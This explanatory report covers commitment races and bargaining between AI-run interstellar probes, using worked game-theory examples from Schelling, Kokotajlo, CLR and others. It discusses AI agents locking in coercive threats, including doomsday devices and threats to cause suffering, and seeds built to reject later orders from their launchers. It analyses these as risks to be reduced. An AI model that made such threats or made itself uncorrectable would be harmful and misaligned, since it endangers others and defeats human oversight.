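# Commitment races, surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements for AI seeds launched into space

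## What is a launched AI seed, and what would stop it from renegotiating?

A self-replicating probe, often called a von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that would travel to another star, build copies of itself from material it finds there, and send the copies on to further stars. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose writings on self-copying machines came out in 1966, after his death. Nobody has built such a probe. No operator could steer one from light years away, so designs usually put an artificial intelligence in charge. A *seed* is an AI-run probe of this kind, sent to settle other star systems under rules set before launch. Its *launcher* is whoever builds and sends it, which might be a civilization, a state, a company or another AI.

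Some of those rules would have to deal with conflict. A seed may encounter a *counterpart*, meaning another agent that wants the same star system, such as a rival's seed or an alien civilization. The launcher has to decide how much of the system the seed should insist on, and whether it should ever give in to a threat or make one. If the launcher gets these decisions wrong and nobody can correct them later, two seeds could fight a war that neither launcher wanted. Two ideas from research on conflict between AIs might limit the damage. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal, of no value to the agent that adds it, meant to draw threats away from what that agent does value. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whichever of the allowed original strategies they use. How much either idea has to accomplish before launch depends on how much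 anyone can still change a seed's rules afterwards.

### How a seed would spread

The most detailed plan is in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). They distinguish the replicator, which copies itself, from the probe, which is the replicator plus the rocket that slows it down. They assume the replicator weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms, reasoning that an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into an oak. Their upper limit is 500 tons, from a cautious 1980 design by Robert Freitas that would need 500 years to copy itself.

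The launch energy would come from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Machines would take Mercury apart to build the swarm, which would take 31 years on the paper's assumptions. Coilguns or lasers at home would launch each probe, so it would carry only the fuel it needs to brake. A 35-ton probe with a fission rocket could travel at half the speed of light, and a 5-kilogram probe with an antimatter rocket could travel at 99% of it. The slower fleet could reach about 116 million galaxies and the faster one about 4.1 billion. At the higher speed a speck of dust can destroy a probe, so the plan sends 40 to each galaxy. The most energy-intensive version of the launch would use six hours of the Sun's output, but with 500-ton replicators it would use 11,400 years of output.

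On arrival the probe brakes, lands on a planet or asteroid, mines it, builds collectors around the local star and launches copies at every other star in the galaxy more or less at once. Two or three generations of copying would reach nearly every star. In a 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman describes a longer chain, in which seeds hop from star to star and then from galaxy to galaxy. The number of hops matters because the rules could change each time a seed is copied. Armstrong and Sandberg think a few generations leave little room for drift. Shulman adds that machines can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes, which makes a meaningful mutation many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. So the original rules, including any bad ones, could plausibly arrive intact after a very long journey.

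Rules would also take up little room. Shulman estimates that instructions for what to do after settlement would add perhaps one part in a billion to the data on board and might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. His post is about instructions to create happy societies, but rules for bargaining would presumably be just as light, so payload limits would not be a good reason to leave them out.

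The engineering for such launches is speculative, and Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest points in their own analysis. With ten times as much large-grained dust, leaving our own small group of galaxies would become problematic. Speeds from actual design studies are also lower. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) cites 12% of light speed for the fusion rocket of Project Daedalus and up to 20% for the tiny laser-driven sails of Breakthrough Starshot, and points out that colonizers would also need a reason to go. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) calls a self-copying probe far beyond present ability. However, an older review by the Global Priorities Project found no book or scientific paper arguing that interstellar settlement is impossible in principle. Its most pessimistic interviewee, the novelist Charles Stross, still thought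 settlement likely if AI and robotics advance far enough.

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) models self-spreading machines using only how often they arise, how fast they travel and when they could first have appeared. Even at a tenth of light speed, with a start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, they would have overrun half the universe by now if they arose more than about once per million galaxies. Near light speed, once per billion galaxies is enough. Since nothing has overrun us, Kipping treats this as a sharp limit on how common such aggressive machines can be. If that is right, the first counterpart a human seed meets may well be another human seed.

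### Slow messages

Once a seed has left, its launcher might be unable to renegotiate its rules because messages take too long, because the seed is designed to reject new instructions, or because the expansion of the universe has put it out of reach. Discussions of runaway probes tend to emphasize the delay, which is a weaker obstacle to renegotiation than it seems.

The reason is that signals outrun probes. A probe moving at speed *v* needs a time *d/v* to cover a distance *d*, while a radio or laser signal, moving at the speed of light *c*, needs only *d/c*. Ignoring cosmic expansion, an update therefore reaches the target before the probe does if the launcher sends it within

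*d/v − d/c*

of launch. For a target 10,000 light years away, simple arithmetic gives these windows:

| Speed of the probe | Journey time | Window for an update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12*c* (Daedalus study) | 83,300 years | 73,300 years |
| 0.2*c* (Starshot study) | 50,000 years | 40,000 years |
| 0.5*c* (fission rocket) | 20,000 years | 10,000 years |
| 0.8*c* (fusion rocket) | 12,500 years | 2,500 years |
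| 0.99*c* (antimatter rocket) | 10,101 years | 101 years |

At half light speed, the launcher has ten thousand years to notice a mistake and send a fix that reaches the seed before it acts at its destination. At 99% of light speed, the launcher has about a century. Stops on the way lengthen this window. Suppose, for illustration, that a seed covers the same distance at 0.99*c* in ten hops and pauses for 500 years at each of the nine stops to copy itself. The pauses add 4,500 years, so the window grows from 101 years to about 4,600. An update that misses the window arrives after the seed has started acting, which may be too late if the seed's first act is to start a conflict.

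The seed must be listening to receive new orders, and Armstrong and Sandberg expect the contents of a probe to lie inert for most of the flight, so the launcher would have to repeat the message until the seed wakes up. A worse problem is that the launcher's information may be out of date or missing. Suppose a telescope at home shows that somebody already occupies a target system 10,000 light years away. The light took 10,000 years to reach the telescope and new orders would take another 10,000 years to get there, so the seed would act on information 20,000 years old, however fast it travelled. The telescope may also show nothing. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, shows that an expanding civilization could stay invisible until it collides with another by delaying conspicuous activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer reveal the expansion.

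Those at home can send the seed new orders and have plenty of time to change their minds, but messages travel too slowly for the seed to consult them during a crisis. If it reaches its target, finds something its rules don't cover and asks what to do, the question and its answer will take 20,000 years, however fast the seed travelled. Enforcement from afar is slow for the same reason. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that when an aggressor conquers a galaxy, its neighbours might take millions of years to find out and prepare a response. The essay therefore proposes putting an enforcing AI aboard every probe. It also proposes that legitimate authorities keep sending that AI new policies, which assumes that one-way updates work well enough to be worth having.

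### A seed that refuses orders

A launcher could also build a seed that ignores anything it hears after departure. Shulman writes that a probe's directives could either state the final goals outright or require the probe to comply with further orders that travel behind the frontier of settlement. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that a single decision-maker could set the probes' programming, which "could remain unchangeable".

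Physics doesn't require this design, but a launcher might choose it because a seed that accepts late orders might also accept forged ones, or orders from a later government the launcher would have hated. The launcher might also want others to know that nobody can persuade the seed to drop its demands. The windows in the table are useless with such a design, because a message changes nothing even if it arrives in time. A launcher can also design a seed to accept some changes and refuse others, so it might accept corrections to its star maps but not to its rules of war.

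### Out of reach for good

The space between distant galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. As a result, Ord calculates, a signal sent from Earth today can never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away. If a craft goes more than half that distance, about 8.2 billion light years, neither it nor any message it sends from there can ever reach home, even at the speed of light.

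Those figures are for travel at light speed, and slower seeds lose contact sooner. Ord shows that a craft which keeps up a constant fraction of light speed gets that same fraction of the distance light would. One can treat the 16.5 billion light years as a budget that every leg of a journey draws on. A signal spends one light year of it for each light year it covers, and a seed at half light speed spends two. A seed that travels at half light speed and then reports home spends three light years of budget per light year of distance, so its report gets through only from within 5.5 billion light years. If it asks a question and waits for the reply it spends four, and the limit falls to about 4.1 billion. For a seed travelling at nearly light speed the two limits are 8.2 and 5.5 billion. (The extension to questions and answers is an application of Ord's geometry and does not appear in the paper.)

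The expansion of the universe therefore ends two-way communication well before it stops the launcher's orders from reaching the seed. By the same calculation, a launcher could keep sending instructions to a galaxy 12 billion light years away for more than four billion years, and a fast seed there would receive them but could not reply.

These limits don't apply to a seed that stays within the Local Group, the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies that gravity holds together, because expansion will never separate them. Neighbouring groups will drift out of contact, but only after about 150 billion years, and Ord estimates that they could exchange hundreds of round-trip messages before then. The limits also depend on the standard account of dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion. If the acceleration does not last, there may be no permanent cut-off.

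### Bargaining with whoever is there

A seed that has lost touch with its launcher can still talk to another seed. Two seeds in the same planetary system are only minutes or hours apart by radio, so they can exchange offers and look for a deal for as long as they like, if their rules allow it. Some seeds' rules may forbid it. Armstrong and Sandberg expect some civilizations to launch mainly to stop others from getting there first, and a seed sent for that purpose could easily carry orders to concede nothing. Whether a seed thousands of years from home can settle a dispute peacefully therefore depends on how much freedom its launcher gave it to negotiate.

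The rest of this report often uses four terms from the study of bargaining. A *threat* is a conditional announcement of harm, such as a landlord's warning to a tenant to pay by Friday or be evicted. The landlord is the *threatener* and the tenant is the *target*. *Credibility* is the target's reason to believe that the threatener would carry out the threat. A parent who threatens to turn the car around on the way to the seaside has very little credibility, because the parent wants the holiday too.

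A *commitment* is a restriction on one's own later choices that is hard or impossible to undo. Someone selling a house might leave the sale to an agent, with written orders to take no less than $300,000, and then go hiking for a month without a phone. The agent will refuse an offer of $290,000, even if the seller would have accepted it. A seed is in much the same position as that agent. The commitment may well get the seller a better price, but if the buyer is also unreachable and has left an agent with orders to pay no more than $290,000, there is no sale. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, as when two nurses swap shifts because each prefers the other's.

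Much of the thinking about how AIs might get caught like the buyer and the seller comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research and grant-making organization. According to its *About us* page, CLR aims to address worst-case risks from advanced AI, and its main ethical concern is to reduce involuntary suffering in humans and other beings. CLR cares about conflict between AIs because a war between very powerful systems could cause enormous suffering.

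AIs may also be unusually good at binding themselves. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions others can audit. This ability could help AIs cooperate, since one could promise to cooperate if and only if the other side has made the same promise. It could also let several parties lock in demands that cannot all be met. If each party gains by binding itself before the others do, the result is a *commitment race*.

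CLR developed this theory for AI systems that bind themselves or their successors, and no published paper appears to use it to model launched seeds. It fits seeds fairly closely, because a seed is a kind of successor that its maker binds and then releases. But CLR's example relies on instructions that the other side can audit, and a seed that meets another launcher's machine around a distant star may have no way to check the instructions that machine was launched with.

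## How can early commitments trap two seeds in a conflict neither wants?

A launcher might give its seed an uncompromising demand because such demands often win. If a rival launcher reasons the same way, their seeds can end up at war over a star system that both sides would rather have shared. Economists described this trap in the 1950s, using examples of house sales and trucks on narrow roads. Researchers on AI conflict have since argued that machines could fall into it more easily than people.

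### Why it pays to commit first

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) explains why bargainers can get a better price by limiting their own options, as the house seller with the unreachable agent did. In his example, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. If the seller can see the bet and can't get it cancelled, the seller's best choice is to accept $16,000.

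The seller could have done the same thing first and insisted on $19,000. Schelling considers a society in which anyone can make an unbreakable promise just by saying "cross my heart", so whoever commits to a price first wins. He then supposes that the two sides bargain by letter. A promise binds its author when it is signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. The buyer may sign a promise to pay no more than $16,000 while the seller's letter insisting on $19,000 is already in the post. The sale then falls through, although both would have preferred a sale at either price.

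The game of Chicken has the same structure. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can expect the other to swerve. If both do this at the same moment, neither can avoid the crash.

A commitment works only if the other side learns of it in time. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but an attack comes before the planned announcement. Schelling calls a commitment that the other side can't see a "needless surrender of flexibility". He also says that someone who can't receive messages may have an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment can't deter them. A seed that ignores all messages after departure would have the same advantage if its rivals knew that it ignored them.

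### The race

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies this reasoning to AI. It considers agents that look only at the expected consequences of their choices and ignore how they came to face them. Kokotajlo calls such agents cowards because they give in to a credible threat, however outrageous, whenever they expect resisting to be worse. They also make threats whenever they expect them to work and don't expect retaliation, so Kokotajlo calls them bullies too.

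Suppose two seeds will have to bargain. Whichever commits first can get its way, because the other will adapt to that commitment. Each therefore wants to commit early, but each also has a reason to wait, because more time to study the world and the other seed would lead to better commitments. Kokotajlo argues that the advantage of going first will make both commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. They bind themselves while they still know little, and may not even know what the other has just done.

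Committing "first" here mostly means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, rather than committing earlier in time. An agent can therefore lose out just by learning that the other has committed, which gives it a perverse reason to avoid finding out. Kokotajlo also worries that agents able to work out each other's reasoning without any contact would be under pressure to commit before thinking for very long.

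People rarely make unbreakable commitments or fight ruinous wars over them, but Kokotajlo argues that AIs may differ, because a machine can bind itself by altering its code, some AIs may be hard to retaliate against, and concern for reputation may restrain them less. Reputation would probably restrain seeds even less, because news of a seed's conduct at one star could take thousands of years to reach the next party it deals with. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disaster is the likely outcome, and describes the argument's claims as "weakly held". The risk depends heavily on whether advanced AIs would foresee the trap, which researchers dispute.

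### Two ideas of fairness

AIs can fall into this trap even if they are only trying to defend themselves. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each decide to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, and their rules commit them to all-out war.

Both solutions are standard ways to divide something fairly. The Nash solution picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution picks the best deal in which each side gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

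Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can differ. Suppose seed A could use an entire star system, while seed B could use only half of it. If they split the system equally, A gets 50% of what it could use and B gets 100%. The product of these two shares is 0.5, the highest possible, so the Nash solution is an equal split. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A two thirds of the system and B one third, because each then gets two thirds of what it could use.

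Now suppose A's launcher chose the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B's launcher chose the Nash rule, so A demands two thirds and B demands half. A treats any demand by B for more than a third as bullying, and B treats any demand by A for more than half the same way. Each seed then punishes the other for a demand that the other's launcher considered fair. Launchers would also be tempted to see whichever rule favors their own seed as the more convincing one.

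### Commitments made blind

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simpler example in its 2026 agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in their demands, which add up to 120%, before either learns of the other's.

Distance alone can cause the delay between launchers. If two launchers are 100 light years apart, news of one's commitment takes 100 years to reach the other. If they make commitments less than 100 years apart, each commits without knowing of the other's commitment.

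Suppose both launchers want a star system halfway between them, and their seeds travel at half the speed of light. Launcher A announces a demand for 60% and launches its seed in year 0. Launcher B, which has heard nothing, does the same in year 60. B discovers the clash when A's announcement arrives in year 100. If B sends a correction at once, it will reach the target system in year 150, ten years before B's seed arrives. A learns of B's demand only in year 160, and a correction from A would not reach the system until year 210.

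So B can still prevent the war by giving way, but A can't do anything in time. Schelling says the side in B's position has the "last clear chance", a term from accident law. He writes that the whole purpose of a commitment is to leave that chance to the other side. A launcher that fears ending up like B has a reason to build a seed that accepts no corrections and to announce this early, hoping its rivals will give way instead, but if both launchers do this, nobody can prevent the war.

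Very long distances weaken the race to commit first, at least between agents that have to wait for news of each other. If neither launcher can expect its announcement to arrive before the other commits, neither gains anything by hurrying, though their demands can still clash. Within one solar system, a message takes only minutes or hours, so each rival has a real chance of announcing its commitment before the other commits. Rivals may still commit without knowing what rules the other's seeds follow if those rules are hidden or take a long time to check.

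### A game of 40 or 60

A small game with invented numbers shows how much harm blind commitment can do. The prize is worth 100, and each launcher must fix its seed's demand at either 40 or 60 without knowing the other's choice. If both seeds demand 40, they split the remaining 20 equally and get 50 each. If one demands 60 and the other 40, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 60, they fight and each gets −100. The table lists A's payoff first.

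| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | −100, −100 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. (This is a different idea from the Nash bargaining solution.) In one of this game's equilibria, A always demands 60 and B always demands 40, because each demand is the best reply to the other. In another, the demands are reversed. Neither equilibrium leads to war, but each launcher prefers the one in which its own seed gets 60.

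There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which both launchers choose at random with the same odds. Let *p* be the probability that the other seed demands 60. A launcher can then expect

- from demanding 40: 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 50 − 10*p*
- from demanding 60: 60(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 60 − 160*p*

A launcher will choose at random only if both options are equally good. Setting 50 − 10*p* equal to 60 − 160*p* gives *p* = 1/15. Each seed therefore demands 60 in 1/15 of meetings, and both demand 60 in 1/15 × 1/15 = 1/225 of meetings. Each side expects 50 − 10/15, or about 49.33, compared with the 50 it would get if both always demanded 40.

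That looks like a mild problem, and a worse war makes it milder still. If a war left each side with −1,000 instead of −100, the same calculation gives *p* = 1/105 and a war in about one in 11,000 meetings. Fights are more likely when they do less harm. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) describes two people who can each claim an asset worth 99 or leave it to the other, and who each lose only 1 if they fight. In the symmetric equilibrium, each claims it 99% of the time, so they nearly always fight and on average gain nothing.

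The low rate of war in the 40-or-60 game also depends on both launchers correctly estimating how likely the other is to demand 60. Suppose each believes the chance is only 1 in 20. Demanding 60 then seems worth 52 and demanding 40 only 49.5, so both demand 60 and war is certain. If they had put the chance at 1 in 10, both would have demanded 40. A launcher that has never met its counterpart could easily be wrong by that much.

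The timing of the launcher's random choice also matters. If every seed draws its own demand on arrival, a million meetings would lead to about 4,400 wars. If each launcher draws once and copies the result into all its seeds, there is a 224 in 225 chance of no wars and a 1 in 225 chance of a million. The average is the same, but with copying, one draw per launcher decides the outcome of every meeting.

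### What would make one outcome more likely

The launchers can't tell from the payoffs which of the three equilibria to expect. Myerson, following Schelling, argues that shared expectations have to settle it. If everyone in a society agrees that the asset belongs to one of the two people, that person claims it and the other leaves it alone, even if both are entirely selfish. Almost any convention can work. Animals contesting a territory often play a version of Chicken in which the occupant stands firm and the intruder leaves, but in one species of spider the occupant leaves when an intruder arrives.

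Two human launchers would share many conventions, which might well include "whoever lands first keeps it," but a human launcher and an alien one might share none. If they didn't know about each other, they also couldn't agree on a convention before launch.

An experiment with people gives some grounds for optimism. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) asked pairs of participants to divide 12 euros. One person proposed a division and the other accepted or refused. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, both could first make an irrevocable commitment without knowing the other's. Under the standard assumption that people are selfish, and with a little uncertainty about the other's choice, the responder should commit to 10 euros and the proposer should make no commitment. Instead, both tended to commit to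 half. By the later rounds, these pairs lost almost no money, while pairs who couldn't commit still lost money through disagreements.

Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results. If launchers share such norms, their seeds might fare as well as the participants did. But an even split of 12 euros is an obvious compromise, and there may be no obvious compromise if the two seeds value a star system differently, as in the example of the rival fairness rules.

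Without shared norms, the theory suggests that players will demand far more than 60%. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies players who can either stay flexible or give up a little of their payoff to commit to a demand. If both stay flexible, each gets a share settled in advance. Committing is therefore worthwhile only if a player demands more than that share, and if both players do so, their demands clash. This means a commitment helps only against a player who has stayed flexible, and who would concede the whole prize as readily as 60%. In a single round of bargaining, players who commit always demand the whole prize.

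Repeated bargaining can produce much fairer results. In Pei's main model, the players divide a new prize every period, and each division sets the precedent for the next. If the players are patient and lose little by committing, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every period. Two seeds dividing a star's energy output would be in a similar position if they could choose their demands again each year. But if a launcher permanently fixes its seed's demand before departure, it makes that choice only once, so the single-round result is the closer match.

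### Why "I will back down if we clash" does not help

A launcher might hope to avoid war with an escape clause, such as "demand 60, but drop to 40 if the other seed has also locked in 60". The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a rule of this kind and explains that an AI might keep its unconditional commitment instead, because others could see the clause and exploit it by making high demands.

The 40-or-60 game shows this. When a seed with the clause meets a seed that demands 60 without one, it backs down and gets 40, and the other gets 60. If both have the clause, both lower their demands to 40 and each gets 50. If neither has it, they fight. These are the same payoffs as in the table, with "include the clause" in place of "demand 40" and "leave it out" in place of "demand 60", so the launchers are back in the game they were trying to escape. This happens because the clause makes a seed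 give up the disputed share. A clause that only made the fight less destructive would change the launchers' incentives.

### Locked-in threats

In the game, the seeds fight only because their demands are incompatible. A launcher could also lock in a threat, which is carried out only if the target refuses, whereas a locked-in demand, such as taking 60% of the system, applies whatever the other side does. Schelling points out that the threatener wants only the threat's effect on the target and has nothing to gain from carrying it out.

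The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a negotiation between two AIs over the values of a successor. One will demand a 50% share of those values no matter what. The other will demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. If both have locked in these policies, the device goes off, although by then it can't win anything for the AI that triggers it.

A threatener has little reason to keep its threats small. In another invented example, a peaceful split would give the threatener 50. If it makes a threat, it gets 80 when the target concedes and −50 when the target refuses and it follows through. Compared with the peaceful split, it would gain 30 or lose 100, so the threat is worth making if the chance of a concession is above 100/130, or about 77%. The harm to the target affects this calculation only because a more frightening threat makes a concession more likely. Schelling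 writes that a threat can't be too large to deter, unless its size makes it hard to believe. People often don't believe a monstrous threat because they expect the threatener to back out. An AI that could prove it had bound itself to carry out the threat would remove that doubt, and with it one of the main limits on how bad threats can get.

The target can protect itself by committing never to give in, but only if it does so before the threatener commits. After that, refusing to give in guarantees the harm. So there can be a race here too, between launchers that want to make threats and launchers that want to be immune to them. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, their seeds may meet with one bound to refuse the threat and the other therefore bound to carry it out.

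Executed threats could be worse than any ordinary war. Two seeds fighting over a star system each have a reason to limit the damage, because both want something left at the end. A threatener instead chooses a harm based on how much the target minds it. The natural choice is a *default threat*, which is a threat to harm something that the target, or whoever built it, originally cared about. If a launcher cared most about preventing suffering, the most effective threat against its seed might be to cause suffering on an enormous scale.

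Schelling notes that when a threat has failed but the threatener has not yet carried it out, both sides would like to undo the commitment. They may still be unable to, because each way of undoing it leads to a different outcome and they disagree about which outcome they want. Human negotiators can sometimes escape by finding an excuse, such as reinterpreting what someone originally promised. A seed could do the same only if the rules its launcher gave it allowed this.

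## Would more capable AIs avoid such traps without help?

Launchers that can build interstellar probes will presumably have very intelligent AIs to advise them, and those AIs might be clever enough to avoid a war that nobody wants. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case in a comment on *The Commitment Races problem*. In his view, committing first helps only if the other side foolishly gives in to anyone who looks committed. Sensible agents wouldn't give in, so they would have no reason to race.

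### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Yudkowsky's example is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder who takes anything better than nothing will accept $1, so a proposer who commits to keeping $9 will get $9. Yudkowsky doubts that truly rational agents would play this way, especially if the less capable agent ends up with the $9.

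Yudkowsky would instead refuse just often enough to make demanding more than a fair share unprofitable. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair and the proposer demands $6. The responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 and would do better to ask for $5. A demand for $9 succeeds slightly less than 5/9 of the time. In general, a responder who thinks the proposer's fair share is *f* accepts a larger demand *d* with a probability just under *f/d*. Committing earlier doesn't help the proposer, because the probability depends only on the size of the demand.

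The policy costs the responder money whenever it meets a greedy proposer. If the proposer demands $9, the responder gets about 56 cents on average, instead of the $1 it would get by accepting. But proposers who know the policy have no reason to demand $9. The policy also tolerates honest mistakes better than refusing every unfair offer would, because a slightly unfair demand, such as $5.10, fails only about 2% of the time.

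### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

Some disagreements about fairness are much larger than ten cents. In the earlier example of rival fairness rules, seed A demanded two thirds of a star system and seed B demanded half, so they fought. If B instead follows Yudkowsky's policy, it accepts A's demand with a probability just under 1/2 ÷ 2/3, or 3/4. A can then expect about half of the system and B about a quarter, and refusals waste the rest.

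That assumes the only loss from a refusal is the prize itself. If a refusal starts a war, B can deter A with fewer refusals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the whole system is worth 100 and a war leaves each side with −100. If B accepts with probability *q*, A can expect 66.7*q* − 100(1 − *q*). B wants this to be just below the 50 it considers fair, so it sets *q* just under 0.9. The seeds then fight in about one meeting in ten. That is far better than a certain war, but B can expect only about 20, when it could have had 33 by always accepting.

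A's launcher could have avoided the risk by demanding only half, if it had known B's policy. But to A's launcher, accepting half would look like giving in to a bully. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that even if all fair-minded agents agree on what is fair, the policy prevents conflict only if nearly every capable agent adopts it or the others adapt their demands to it. An agent that uses the policy refuses to adapt its own demands because it doesn't want others to exploit it, and its counterpart may refuse for the same reason.

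Yudkowsky has also suggested a way to limit the harm from such disagreements. Each side proposes the deal it considers fair, then makes a series of counteroffers, each worse for both sides than the last. One side might propose 100 each, then 98 for itself and 99 for the other side, then 96 and 98. Unless one side's idea of fairness is extreme, the two should eventually reach a deal that is wasteful but much better than a war. Neither gains by starting with a bigger demand. DiGiovanni objects that an AI which expects its rival to back down anyway may refuse to take part, because the rival might demand more once it knew that the worst conflict was ruled out.

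### Being clever may not be enough

Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky about rational agents but replied that the AIs people build may not reason this way. If asked today for a theory of rational choice, experts would probably offer a standard one, in which an agent takes the other side's move as given and picks the best response. Such an agent accepts the $1 in the ultimatum game. An AI might also learn this habit early, because the habit works well in tasks without bargaining, and the AI might already be in a race by the time it could redesign itself. A launcher could make a similar mistake by giving its seed a textbook rule that is easy to write and check.

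Wei Dai, who devised one of the decision theories in this debate, went further and doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic structural problem with no known solution, and said his earlier comment had only described properties a solution should have.

Kokotajlo was fairly hopeful in later comments. Human societies mostly function even though humans are bad at handling threats, and Kokotajlo expects AIs to do better. Most real agents have also learned some defences against bullies from their history. Dai answered that AIs which learn from humans, or defer to them, may end up no better than humans at handling threats. Kokotajlo agreed about AIs that defer to humans, and still considers the risk unacceptably high.

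DiGiovanni explains why skill at other problems might not carry over to bargaining. In some problems, everyone wants the same outcome but can't trust the others to do their part. Better technology can help here, for example by making conditional promises possible. In bargaining, the parties want different outcomes, and each may use its extra ability to get more for itself. The researcher Martín Soto compares this to the board game Go, where making a program stronger helps it beat humans but not copies of itself.

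Experience might not lead all AIs to the same bargaining method either. DiGiovanni points out that the best method depends on whom one bargains with, so AIs that have dealt with different opponents may learn different methods. Launchers around different stars would be an extreme case, because their AIs might have had no opponents in common. AIs launched from the same solar system would be more likely to learn the same method.

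DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Fair demands should be more common than aggressive ones because more agents will accept them, which makes them safer. The worry is about exceptions, such as an AI with unusual values that minds war much less than its rivals do.

### Choosing as if before learning anything

Some researchers expect advanced AIs to escape commitment races by being *updateless*. An updateless agent follows whatever policy would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. The standard example is a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, a stranger asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the stranger gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying loses you $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450, so an updateless agent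 pays.

In a game of Chicken, an ordinary driver who sees the other throw out the steering wheel will swerve. An updateless driver follows the policy that would have looked best beforehand. That may be to drive straight on, because an opponent who expects that response will keep the wheel. An updateless agent therefore doesn't need to rush to commit, since it can learn about the other side first and still act as if it had committed at the start. A seed could then study its counterpart on arrival without becoming easier to coerce.

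Soto argues that this doesn't remove the problem. The other side can exploit an agent that lets its choice depend on what they do, but an agent that doesn't may crash into someone who won't swerve. An updateless agent uses its *prior*, the probabilities it gave to different possibilities at the outset, to decide how far its choice should depend on such information. Two updateless agents with different priors can choose policies that clash: if both began by thinking that the other would probably swerve, both drive straight on.

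Yudkowsky replied to Soto that updateless agents never need to avoid information, because they can learn anything and then react as their earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the earlier self still has to choose those reactions and that no rule for choosing them works for every prior. DiGiovanni similarly concludes that two agents that each ignore the other's demand are back in a game of Chicken in which both move at once.

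In the 40-or-60 game, war was certain when both launchers underestimated the chance that the other would demand 60. If their seeds are updateless, learning more on arrival doesn't help, because each seed acts on its launcher's original estimate.

### Thinking of something new

A prior can also leave out a possibility altogether. For example, a launcher might never have imagined that anyone could consider the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fair. An updateless seed that stuck to its launcher's prior would have to ignore this possibility even after meeting a counterpart that used that solution.

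In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose a remedy. When an open-minded agent thinks of a new possibility, it asks what probability it should have assigned to that possibility at the beginning. It then switches to the policy that would have been best under this corrected prior, as far as its past actions allow. Unlike an agent that learns in the ordinary way, it does not treat what it has just seen as evidence about which possibility is true.

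Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor that moves first and knows how she will respond to each move. Alice loses 1 if she swerves, 10 if they crash, and nothing if only the predictor swerves. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will never swerve. At first she has thought only of normal predictors, so she plans never to swerve. Then the predictor drives straight at her, and it occurs to her that some predictors might be "crazy" and never swerve.

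Let *p* be the probability she now thinks she should have assigned at the start to meeting a crazy predictor. If she never swerves, she crashes only into crazy predictors, so her expected loss is 10*p*. If she instead swerves whenever the predictor doesn't, she loses 1 against either kind, because a normal predictor would foresee this and drive straight. She should therefore swerve if *p* is above 1/10.

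This makes Alice exploitable. A normal predictor can drive straight at her so that she thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. Macé and colleagues also consider an agent that refuses to change its policy whenever doing so would let others exploit it. That agent never falls for the trick, but it crashes into every predictor that really is crazy. They show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its own corrected prior. They prefer the agent that others can sometimes exploit.

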